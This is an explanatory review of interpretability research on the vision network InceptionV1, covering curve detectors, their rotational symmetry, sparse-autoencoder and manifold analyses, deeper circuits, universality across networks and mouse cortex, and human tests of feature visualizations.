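To test whether the curve detectors form a family, the group took photographs that excited one of them and rotated the images. The neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred angle, and as one neuron stopped firing, another began. The ten neurons' preferred angles are not evenly spaced, and their combined tuning curves have two large gaps and some smaller ones. The group thought that "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two different angles, helped fill these gaps.

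The group used artificial curves to vary one property at a time. The best of these curves raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their dataset average. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The neurons also responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partly even to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius. Each neuron responded to tighter curves over a wider range of angles, because a tight arc contains more directions than a nearly straight one.

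The group also drew sharp corners to test whether the neurons responded to any shape at the right angle. The neurons responded mainly when one side of the corner lined up with part of their preferred curve. The response grew stronger as the group rounded the corner.

In the same drawings, tiny changes in angle or curvature, barely visible to a person, could move the response by several standard deviations. The group called the neurons "fragile and non-robust" and found the same problem as early as the Gabor filters of conv2d1. Since varying just angle and curvature was enough to reveal this, the group expected changes to individual pixels to have worse effects. The generality claim therefore describes how the neurons respond to broad changes in a curve and does not guarantee similar responses to two curves that look the same.

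### The circuit and its rotating weights

The network builds these neurons in stages, from Gabor filters to lines and small curves, and then to the larger curves of mixed3b. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each earlier curve neuron to each later one. When the two prefer similar angles, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. Earlier neurons therefore excite the later one when they detect small curves that touch its preferred curve at any point along it. Olah and colleagues called these small curves "tangent curves". Earlier neurons with the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron along the same path.

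This inhibition probably also makes the later neurons more selective. Curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees. The group called these responses "echoes", and the ten curve neurons in mixed3b do not have them.

The grid of weights turns with the neuron's preferred angle, as it does for the high-low frequency detectors. Mathematicians write the general condition for equivariance as

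f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the image around one point, g is a rotation, and f(x) lists the responses of the ten curve detectors. On the left, the image turns before the network processes it. On the right, the network processes the original image and the ten responses then move along the list. If the detectors were evenly spaced, turning the image by 36 degrees would move every response one place along. The weights have a matching symmetry:

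W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

If T rotates both the earlier neuron a and the later neuron b by the same angle, the connection between them also rotates but otherwise stays the same. A researcher who understands one curve detector therefore understands most of the others.

The symmetry is only approximate, because nothing in the design of InceptionV1 enforces it. Olah and colleagues illustrated the symmetry with four curve detectors chosen for their clean weights and even spacing. They warned that some families have missing members and that one neuron may have slightly different connections from the rest. They also trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly but learned curve detectors, as they had predicted.

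### A curve detector written by hand

To test whether they understood the circuit, the group built one themselves. Olah made a first version without copying the weights from InceptionV1, and Cammarata expanded it. According to Olah, it contained hundreds of neurons across five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. A handful of rules could generate all of the roughly 50,000 weights because so many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another.

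In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the handmade neurons with the natural ones on artificial curves. The two sets responded similarly over a range of radii and orientations, but the handmade neurons coped less well with colours and textures. They therefore reproduce InceptionV1's detection of a curve's shape better than its ability to ignore everything else, which is a large part of the generality claim.

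The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the work on curves "a gold standard" in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. By his account, the group also put the handmade neurons into the circuit and compared its performance. This is a stricter test than matching responses to drawings, because later neurons have to use their output. Nanda also warned that many of the techniques would not work elsewhere.

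The reconstruction shows that the group's algorithm is enough to detect clean curves, but the rest of the original circuit may still matter. Olah and colleagues had already acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many small weights, some of which may help the original neurons handle real photographs.

### The missing orientations

The gaps between the ten neurons remained a puzzle for anyone who expected a complete family. If the missing curve detectors were in superposition, no single neuron would show them. Gorton tested this idea in 2024 with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions:

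x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one position in the image, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards a sum close to x and penalizes the total strength of the features, so that most strengths are zero for any one input.

Gorton trained the SAE on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where the curve detectors are concentrated. This branch has 96 channels, and the SAE had 768 features, eight times as many. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image, and the SAE processed about five billion activations in total. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce little activity, so Gorton sampled strong activations more often.

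Gorton then repeated the 2020 tests with artificial curves. Some of the SAE's features closely matched the known curve neurons, which supports the claim that those neurons respond mainly to curves. Others responded to angles that no single neuron covered, which shows that the network uses combinations of neurons to represent more orientations than the ten curve neurons suggest.

The SAE also separated a double curve detector, 3b:359, into three main features. Two responded to single curves, one at each angle, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single features grew stronger. This suggests that 3b:359 carries two separate features, but it also shows how much the features an SAE finds can depend on its settings.

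Gorton presented these results as examples and did not measure how common such cases are. In a later SAE trained on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there. The first SAE covered only that branch, so it may have missed some features or captured them only in part.

An ordinary SAE returns a long list of features, which a person still has to group into families. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated this step for mixed3b. The method learns features from an image together with rotated and mirrored copies of it, so each feature includes a record of how it changes as the image turns. The resulting clusters largely matched the families found by hand. Curve features repeated only after a full turn, while a line feature repeated after 180 degrees.

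### One feature with an angle inside it

The SAE filled the gaps by adding more detectors, but orientation varies continuously, so there is no natural number of detectors. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) proposed that all the curve detectors are partial views of one feature. Most of the team, which included Cammarata, worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They called the feature a *manifold*, here a continuous loop in the space of activations. A curve's orientation determines its position on the loop. They described the loop as previously undiscovered, though Gorton had mentioned evidence for such a structure in 2024.

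Their tool, a *block-sparse featurizer*, resembles an SAE but learns groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. For each input it selects a few blocks and can use all the directions within them freely. A block's overall strength shows whether its feature is present, and the mix of directions shows which version of the feature it is. An SAE's sparsity constraint counts every direction separately, so an SAE uses the fewest directions per input when it divides a loop into short pieces and gives each piece its own feature.

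Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions, far more than a simple circle needs. One block responded to curves at every orientation. They then turned an artificial curve through 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution m(θ) at each angle θ. They split this into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

m(θ) = average + Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

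Each a and b is a direction inside the block, and ω is the number of repeats. The first three modes carry most of the variance:

| Mode | Repeats every | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 | 360 degrees | 59% |
| ω = 2 | 180 degrees | 18% |
| ω = 3 | 120 degrees | 12% |
| all higher modes | 90 degrees or less | 11% |

The first mode alone would be enough to identify the angle, since it has a different value for each one. The others make it easier to tell nearby angles apart. Suppose a neuron measures how closely the current point on the loop matches the point for its own preferred angle. If each mode traces a perfect circle in its own plane, a curve turned by an angle δ from the preferred one gives the neuron an input of

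0.59 cos δ + 0.18 cos 2δ + 0.12 cos 3δ

At δ = 0 the input is 0.89. At 60 degrees it falls to 0.295 − 0.09 − 0.12 = 0.085, about a tenth of the maximum, whereas the first mode alone would still give half of its maximum. At 180 degrees it is −0.53, which fits the finding that opposing curves suppress the neurons. A set of fairly narrow curve detectors can therefore all take their input from the same loop.

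Fourier modes can describe any response that varies with angle, so some variance in the second and third modes could come from noise or from the featurizer itself. To test this, Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the network's response, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third modes then each carried only about 0.04 percent of the variance, compared with 18.3 and 12.0 percent in the real data. Their shares were even larger in the network's raw response, before the block processed it.

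This baseline rules out noise as the source, but not a set of separate detectors. Ten neurons with smooth, fairly narrow tuning and different preferred angles would also produce variance in the second and third modes. The Fourier analysis therefore cannot show whether the network has one curve feature or many.

The main argument for one feature is simplicity, since a single block can replace a long list of SAE features. The argument for many is that the neurons, unlike the SAE's features, are part of the network. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and the next layer has a separate weight for each. Moving the activations along the loop and measuring the effect on later layers would help settle the question, but Fel and colleagues ran their steering experiments on an image generator, not on InceptionV1.

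### Which of the 2020 claims survive

The claim of causality has held up best. In separate studies, Gorton and Fel's team used different tools and still found that artificial curves excite these parts of the network in an orderly way. The claim of generality also still holds as a description of broad behaviour, but neither study removed the fragility that the group found in 2020.

It is still plausible that the ten neurons are pure, meaning that each has only one function, since several SAE features closely match them and nobody has found a second function. Double curve detectors such as 3b:359, which the group had kept separate from the ten, are not pure.

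The claim that the curve detectors form a family needs the most revision. The ten neurons are rotated versions of one another, as the group said, but they do not cover every orientation evenly. The network represents the missing angles with combinations of neurons, which the group could not see by studying neurons one at a time.

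## How far the findings hold in deeper layers and other networks, 2020 to 2026

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the first five layers of InceptionV1. Deeper layers respond to heads, wheels and whole objects, which vary in more ways than curves and are harder to draw by computer. Olah's group published much less about these layers. Its most developed example is a circuit for dog heads, which *Zoom In* traces across four layers.

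### Dog heads from two mirrored pathways

Over three layers of the circuit, one set of neurons builds up a detector for dog heads facing left, while a mirrored set builds up one for heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other. Neurons at the end take input from both sets and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases".

A simplified version shows what the inhibition adds. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway inhibits the other at full strength, the final neuron computes

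ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L) = |L − R|

A clear head facing either way gives 1, and a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that supports both directions equally gives 0. A neuron that added L and R would give 2 for the jumble. The authors therefore compared the circuit to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The real circuit is less strict, because some parts of a head also influence the later neurons by more direct routes.

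Neurons for a head with a neck are also sensitive to position, responding only when the head is on the correct side. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced all this, since a network could have detected the right parts in any arrangement.

The circuit shows that researchers can sometimes interpret weights well beyond the early layers, but dogs are a favourable case. ImageNet has about a hundred labels for dog breeds, so training favours devoting many neurons to them. Training a network to recognize places would favour such a circuit much less. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights and to publish a full analysis, but the Circuits thread lists no such article.

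### Neurons with several meanings

The polysemantic neuron 4e:55 is a less favourable case. Its optimized images show three separate things: cat faces with whiskers and eyes, furry cat legs, and the shiny fronts of cars.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things make weights hard to interpret. Suppose 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, excites a later neuron that responds to both kittens and lorries. The weight may exist because cat faces are evidence for kittens, because car fronts are evidence for lorries, or for both reasons. It also makes cat legs excite a lorry detector, which may be only a side effect. The three meanings of the first neuron and two of the second give six possible connections, but the network has only one weight (or one grid of weights) for all of them. In the group's example, two neurons with five meanings each have 25 possible connections,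 and adding a third such neuron gives 125 possible routes.

The group's car circuit suggests how this mixing arises. In mixed4c, one neuron detects cars. The next layer has no equally pure car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues argued that the mixing was not a failure to tell cars from dogs, since the network had already separated them.

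A small example shows how superposition can save neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each feature switches on a different pair of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can hold six features. A later neuron can detect the feature on neurons 1 and 2 by computing

ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

This gives 1 for that feature and 0 for the other five. The method fails when features occur together. If one feature switches on neurons 1 and 3 while another switches on 2 and 4, the later neuron outputs 1 for an absent feature. Storing cars among dog neurons therefore causes few errors as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

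The sparse autoencoders that Gorton applied to curves offer a way to separate such features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applies them to the deeper layers mixed4a to mixed4e, using a variant that allows only a fixed number of features, k, to be active at once. The paper gives examples from each layer, which is much less complete than the neuron-by-neuron account the group produced for early vision.

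### The same detectors in other networks

*Zoom In* showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 next to those from InceptionV1 as anecdotal evidence for universality. Olah and colleagues had also seen some of the same features in InceptionV3 and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

Two neurons can respond to the same photographs without detecting the same thing, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector might. To prove that different networks learn the same features and connections, researchers would therefore need to use careful tests to identify a feature in many networks, and then show that the same weights connect it to matching features in other layers.

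In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues found individual neurons that act as these detectors in several networks, at similar relative depths (the layer's position divided by the total number of layers). They also repeated the factorization that had split the detectors' inputs into fine and coarse textures.

| Network | Layer | Depth | Fine and coarse factors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
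| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | yes |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | yes |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | not given | yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | not reported |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | yes |

The factors are stronger evidence than the depths, because they show that different networks build the detectors in the same way. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so its neighbouring layers are more than ten percentage points apart in depth, and a match within four points between two networks is partly luck. The table also covers only convolutional classifiers. The researchers found some candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, which suggests that the feature does not depend on ImageNet's labels, but that version was still trained on photographs.

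*Curve detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reported that every vision model the group had explored in detail contained curve detectors. The group planned three articles, on the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a comparison of models. The thread lists the first two but not the comparison, so readers don't know how many networks the group examined, how many of these neurons it found in each, or whether it failed to find them in any.

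### Bottlenecks and branches

Some of the clean structure found in InceptionV1 could come from its architecture. The bottleneck before mixed3a may have made the two frequency factors clearer, because it makes the expanded weights a product of two smaller matrices, the same form that the factorization fits. But Schubert and colleagues found similar factors in networks without such a bottleneck, so the bottleneck cannot be the whole explanation.

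*Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) described how related neurons gather in one of the four branches of an Inception module. All 30 curve-related neurons of mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If these neurons were spread randomly across the layer, the probability of this would be about (1/5)³⁰, or less than one in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black and white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of 256 neurons.

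Chance cannot plausibly explain this, but the size of the window might, since a 5×5 window covers more of a curve than a 3×3 window does. The authors replied that mixed3a and mixed3b work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features, yet their 5×5 branches specialize in different things. They suggested a feedback loop in training. Once the early part of a branch has some features useful for building curves, the later part can build curves more easily, which in turn encourages the early part to develop better features for them.

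A similar grouping occurs in AlexNet, whose designers split its early layers across two graphics processors. They noticed that one half learned mostly black-and-white edge filters and the other mostly colour filters. Voss and colleagues found that this split returned when they retrained the network, including on photographs of scenes. Even in the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, colour was the main factor separating neurons with different connections to the next layer, and frequency appeared to be the second. Voss and colleagues also built a network with four branches in its first layer. As they had predicted, the branches divided by both colour and frequency.

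Branches therefore seem to expose groups that would partly exist without them, although the evidence is strongest for colour in the earliest layers. Bozoukov found that the 5×5 branches and one 1×1 branch in the deeper layers are specialized, and that similar features stay in branches of the same window size from layer to layer. This consistency let Gorton look for missing curve detectors in a single branch, a shortcut that is unavailable in networks without branches.

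### A partial match in the mouse

Olah and colleagues said in 2020 that if artificial networks could predict an unknown feature of real brains, this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found cells in mice that partly match these detectors.

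Researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They used it to make 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but still produced at least 85 percent of the model's strongest response. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons. The method closely resembles feature visualization with a diversity term, but it also tests the model's predictions on real neurons. The neurons' responses reached 75 percent of their response to the single best image, somewhat below the predicted minimum of 85 percent.

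The images showed that many neurons have a receptive field with two parts. One part responds to any crop of a certain texture, and the other responds only to a fixed pattern. Images built this way activated the real neurons 86 percent as strongly as the original varied images did, while images that filled the whole receptive field with texture reached only 31 percent.

In about 77 percent of 1,200 neurons, the texture part had the higher frequency. The researchers then took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes of different widths and angles. The model predicted that 99.1 percent of the neurons would respond best to an image with a boundary. For 39.2 percent, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency, for 21.6 percent only in angle, and for 38.3 percent in both.

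These cells resemble the detectors in InceptionV1, but they need a particular pattern on the coarse side, where an InceptionV1 detector accepts coarse patterns at almost any angle. The striped-bird test also took place only in the model. Frequency had a weak influence in ordinary photographs, with a median correlation with the predicted response of 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part. The result supports the idea that mice use changes in frequency to find boundaries, but it does not show that they have the same circuit as InceptionV1.

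There is less evidence from monkeys. Entezari and Bair found their blur-contrast units in AlexNet, not in monkeys. Cammarata and colleagues pointed to an experiment on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex. One of the images that activated the neuron most strongly was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards. This resembles the "combing" around InceptionV1's curves, but they called it weak evidence.

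### Testing the pictures on people

The group's explanations depended on researchers judging from pictures what a neuron detects. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people can learn about InceptionV1 from such pictures.

Each participant saw reference images for one channel, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it weakly. These were either optimized images or photographs. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated the channel more. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

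| Experiment | Participants | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Second, same display | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Second, one reference image | 23 | about 65% | 73% |

Optimized images clearly helped participants, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The questions themselves used photographs, which may have given photographs an advantage. The authors replied that the test should use real images because people mostly want to know how a network behaves on them.

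Borowski and colleagues also compared random channels with ones chosen because their pictures looked easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better with the chosen channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the published pictures were not exceptional, although a test with ten people could easily miss a moderate difference. Experts did no better than lay participants.

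The test was designed to be easy. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of a channel's activation, so a participant could succeed with only a rough idea of what the channel detects. A correct answer does not show that the participant could predict the channel's response to a typical photograph, let alone explain how the network computes that response.

Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine networks in 2023. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. The largest network, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as GoogLeNet. Some of the networks were trained on ImageNet alone and others on 400 million images. With photographs, participants scored around 80 percent for every network. Their scores were no higher for any other network than for GoogLeNet, and were lower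 for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, although most differences between networks were not significant.

The researchers then made the task harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with optimized images they fell almost to chance. The researchers tested only two networks this way, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on images with captions. InceptionV1 may show the same drop, but these results are not enough to estimate its size.

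All these tests assume that a network stores one feature in each unit, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, people may fail to predict its responses even when the network represents both clearly. A low score can therefore mean either that a feature is hard to understand or that the unit does not correspond to a single feature. Participants beat chance, so single units carry some understandable information, but the scores do not measure how interpretable combinations of units would be.

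### Pictures that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether an optimized image can completely misrepresent what a neuron responds to. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimized images. The circuit can, for example, pass on the response of a feather unit when the input is a photograph, but that of a doughnut unit when someone is optimizing an image. The optimized image then shows doughnuts, although the unit responds to feathers in ordinary photographs. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

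This requires someone to tamper with the network, so it matters mainly to outside auditors. The authors' second test used the unaltered InceptionV1. They made an optimized image for each label and measured how closely the activations it caused in each layer matched those of photographs with that label:

score = (match with same-label photographs − baseline) / (match between same-label photographs − baseline)

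The baseline is the match between photographs with different labels. A score of 1 means the network processes the optimized image of a cat much as it processes a photograph of a cat, and a score of 0 means the image is no closer to cat photographs than an aeroplane photograph is. The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

The result is a serious problem for anyone who uses these images to explain how the network reaches a label. It has less bearing on curve detectors, because the test used images optimized for the final layer, which pass through the whole network, while images optimized for curve detectors pass through only a few layers. The group's evidence for curve detectors also included photographs, drawings and a handmade circuit.

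Geirhos and colleagues also argued mathematically that optimized images are limited as evidence. Such an image shows where a neuron's response is highest, but two functions can have the same highest and lowest points and differ everywhere else. Without knowing more about the function, nobody can guarantee a useful prediction for a new image. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary neurons may be more predictable. The paper recomm 

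ended using optimized images to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. High-low frequency detectors are a good example, because a strange optimized image suggested the hypothesis and evidence from the weights later supported it.

### How much the choice of network flatters the method

Choosing a network for its meaningful neurons could make the method look better than it is. The nine-network comparison suggests that any such bias is modest for single units, since most networks scored about the same with photographs. Some bias is still possible, because GoogLeNet scored near the top.

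Two details of that comparison may also have favoured GoogLeNet. First, the standard visualization settings suited it best. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity penalty for each of the other networks, but could not revisit every design choice. The photograph scores are the fairer comparison because photographs need no such tuning. Second, the researchers drew GoogLeNet's units only from the ends of its Inception modules, while for other convolutional networks they included units from layers inside the blocks, which may be harder to interpret.

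Selection bias is harder to correct for in circuits than in pictures of units. A random sample of units can show whether the pictures are typical, but no study covered here took a random sample of circuits and counted how many of them researchers could explain. The published circuits concern curves, frequency, dogs and cars, where the group had already found a clear explanation.

### What carries over to vision transformers

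Vision transformers cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. How much one patch influences another depends on the image, so attention has no equivalent of the fixed grid of weights between two curve neurons in InceptionV1. A researcher reading circuits in a vision transformer also has to explain why attention connects particular patches in a particular image.

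Collecting photographs that activate a unit works in a transformer without modification, and Zimmermann and colleagues did this for two vision transformers. But they left out optimized images because in 2023 they found no generally accepted way to make them for vision transformers, and one step of the available method seemed hard to justify.

Single units may also be a worse starting point in transformers. Like residual networks, transformers add each block's output to a running total that later blocks take as input. *Branch Specialization* predicted that this total would be unusually polysemantic in residual networks, and advised studying the units inside the blocks. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise tested only units inside the transformers' feedforward layers, which process each image patch separately.

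Sparse autoencoders avoid some of these difficulties because they need only a layer's activations, whether a convolution or a transformer produced them. Researchers can then explain the features an autoencoder finds instead of individual neurons, but they still have to work out the circuits through which attention and feedforward layers turn one set of features into the next.
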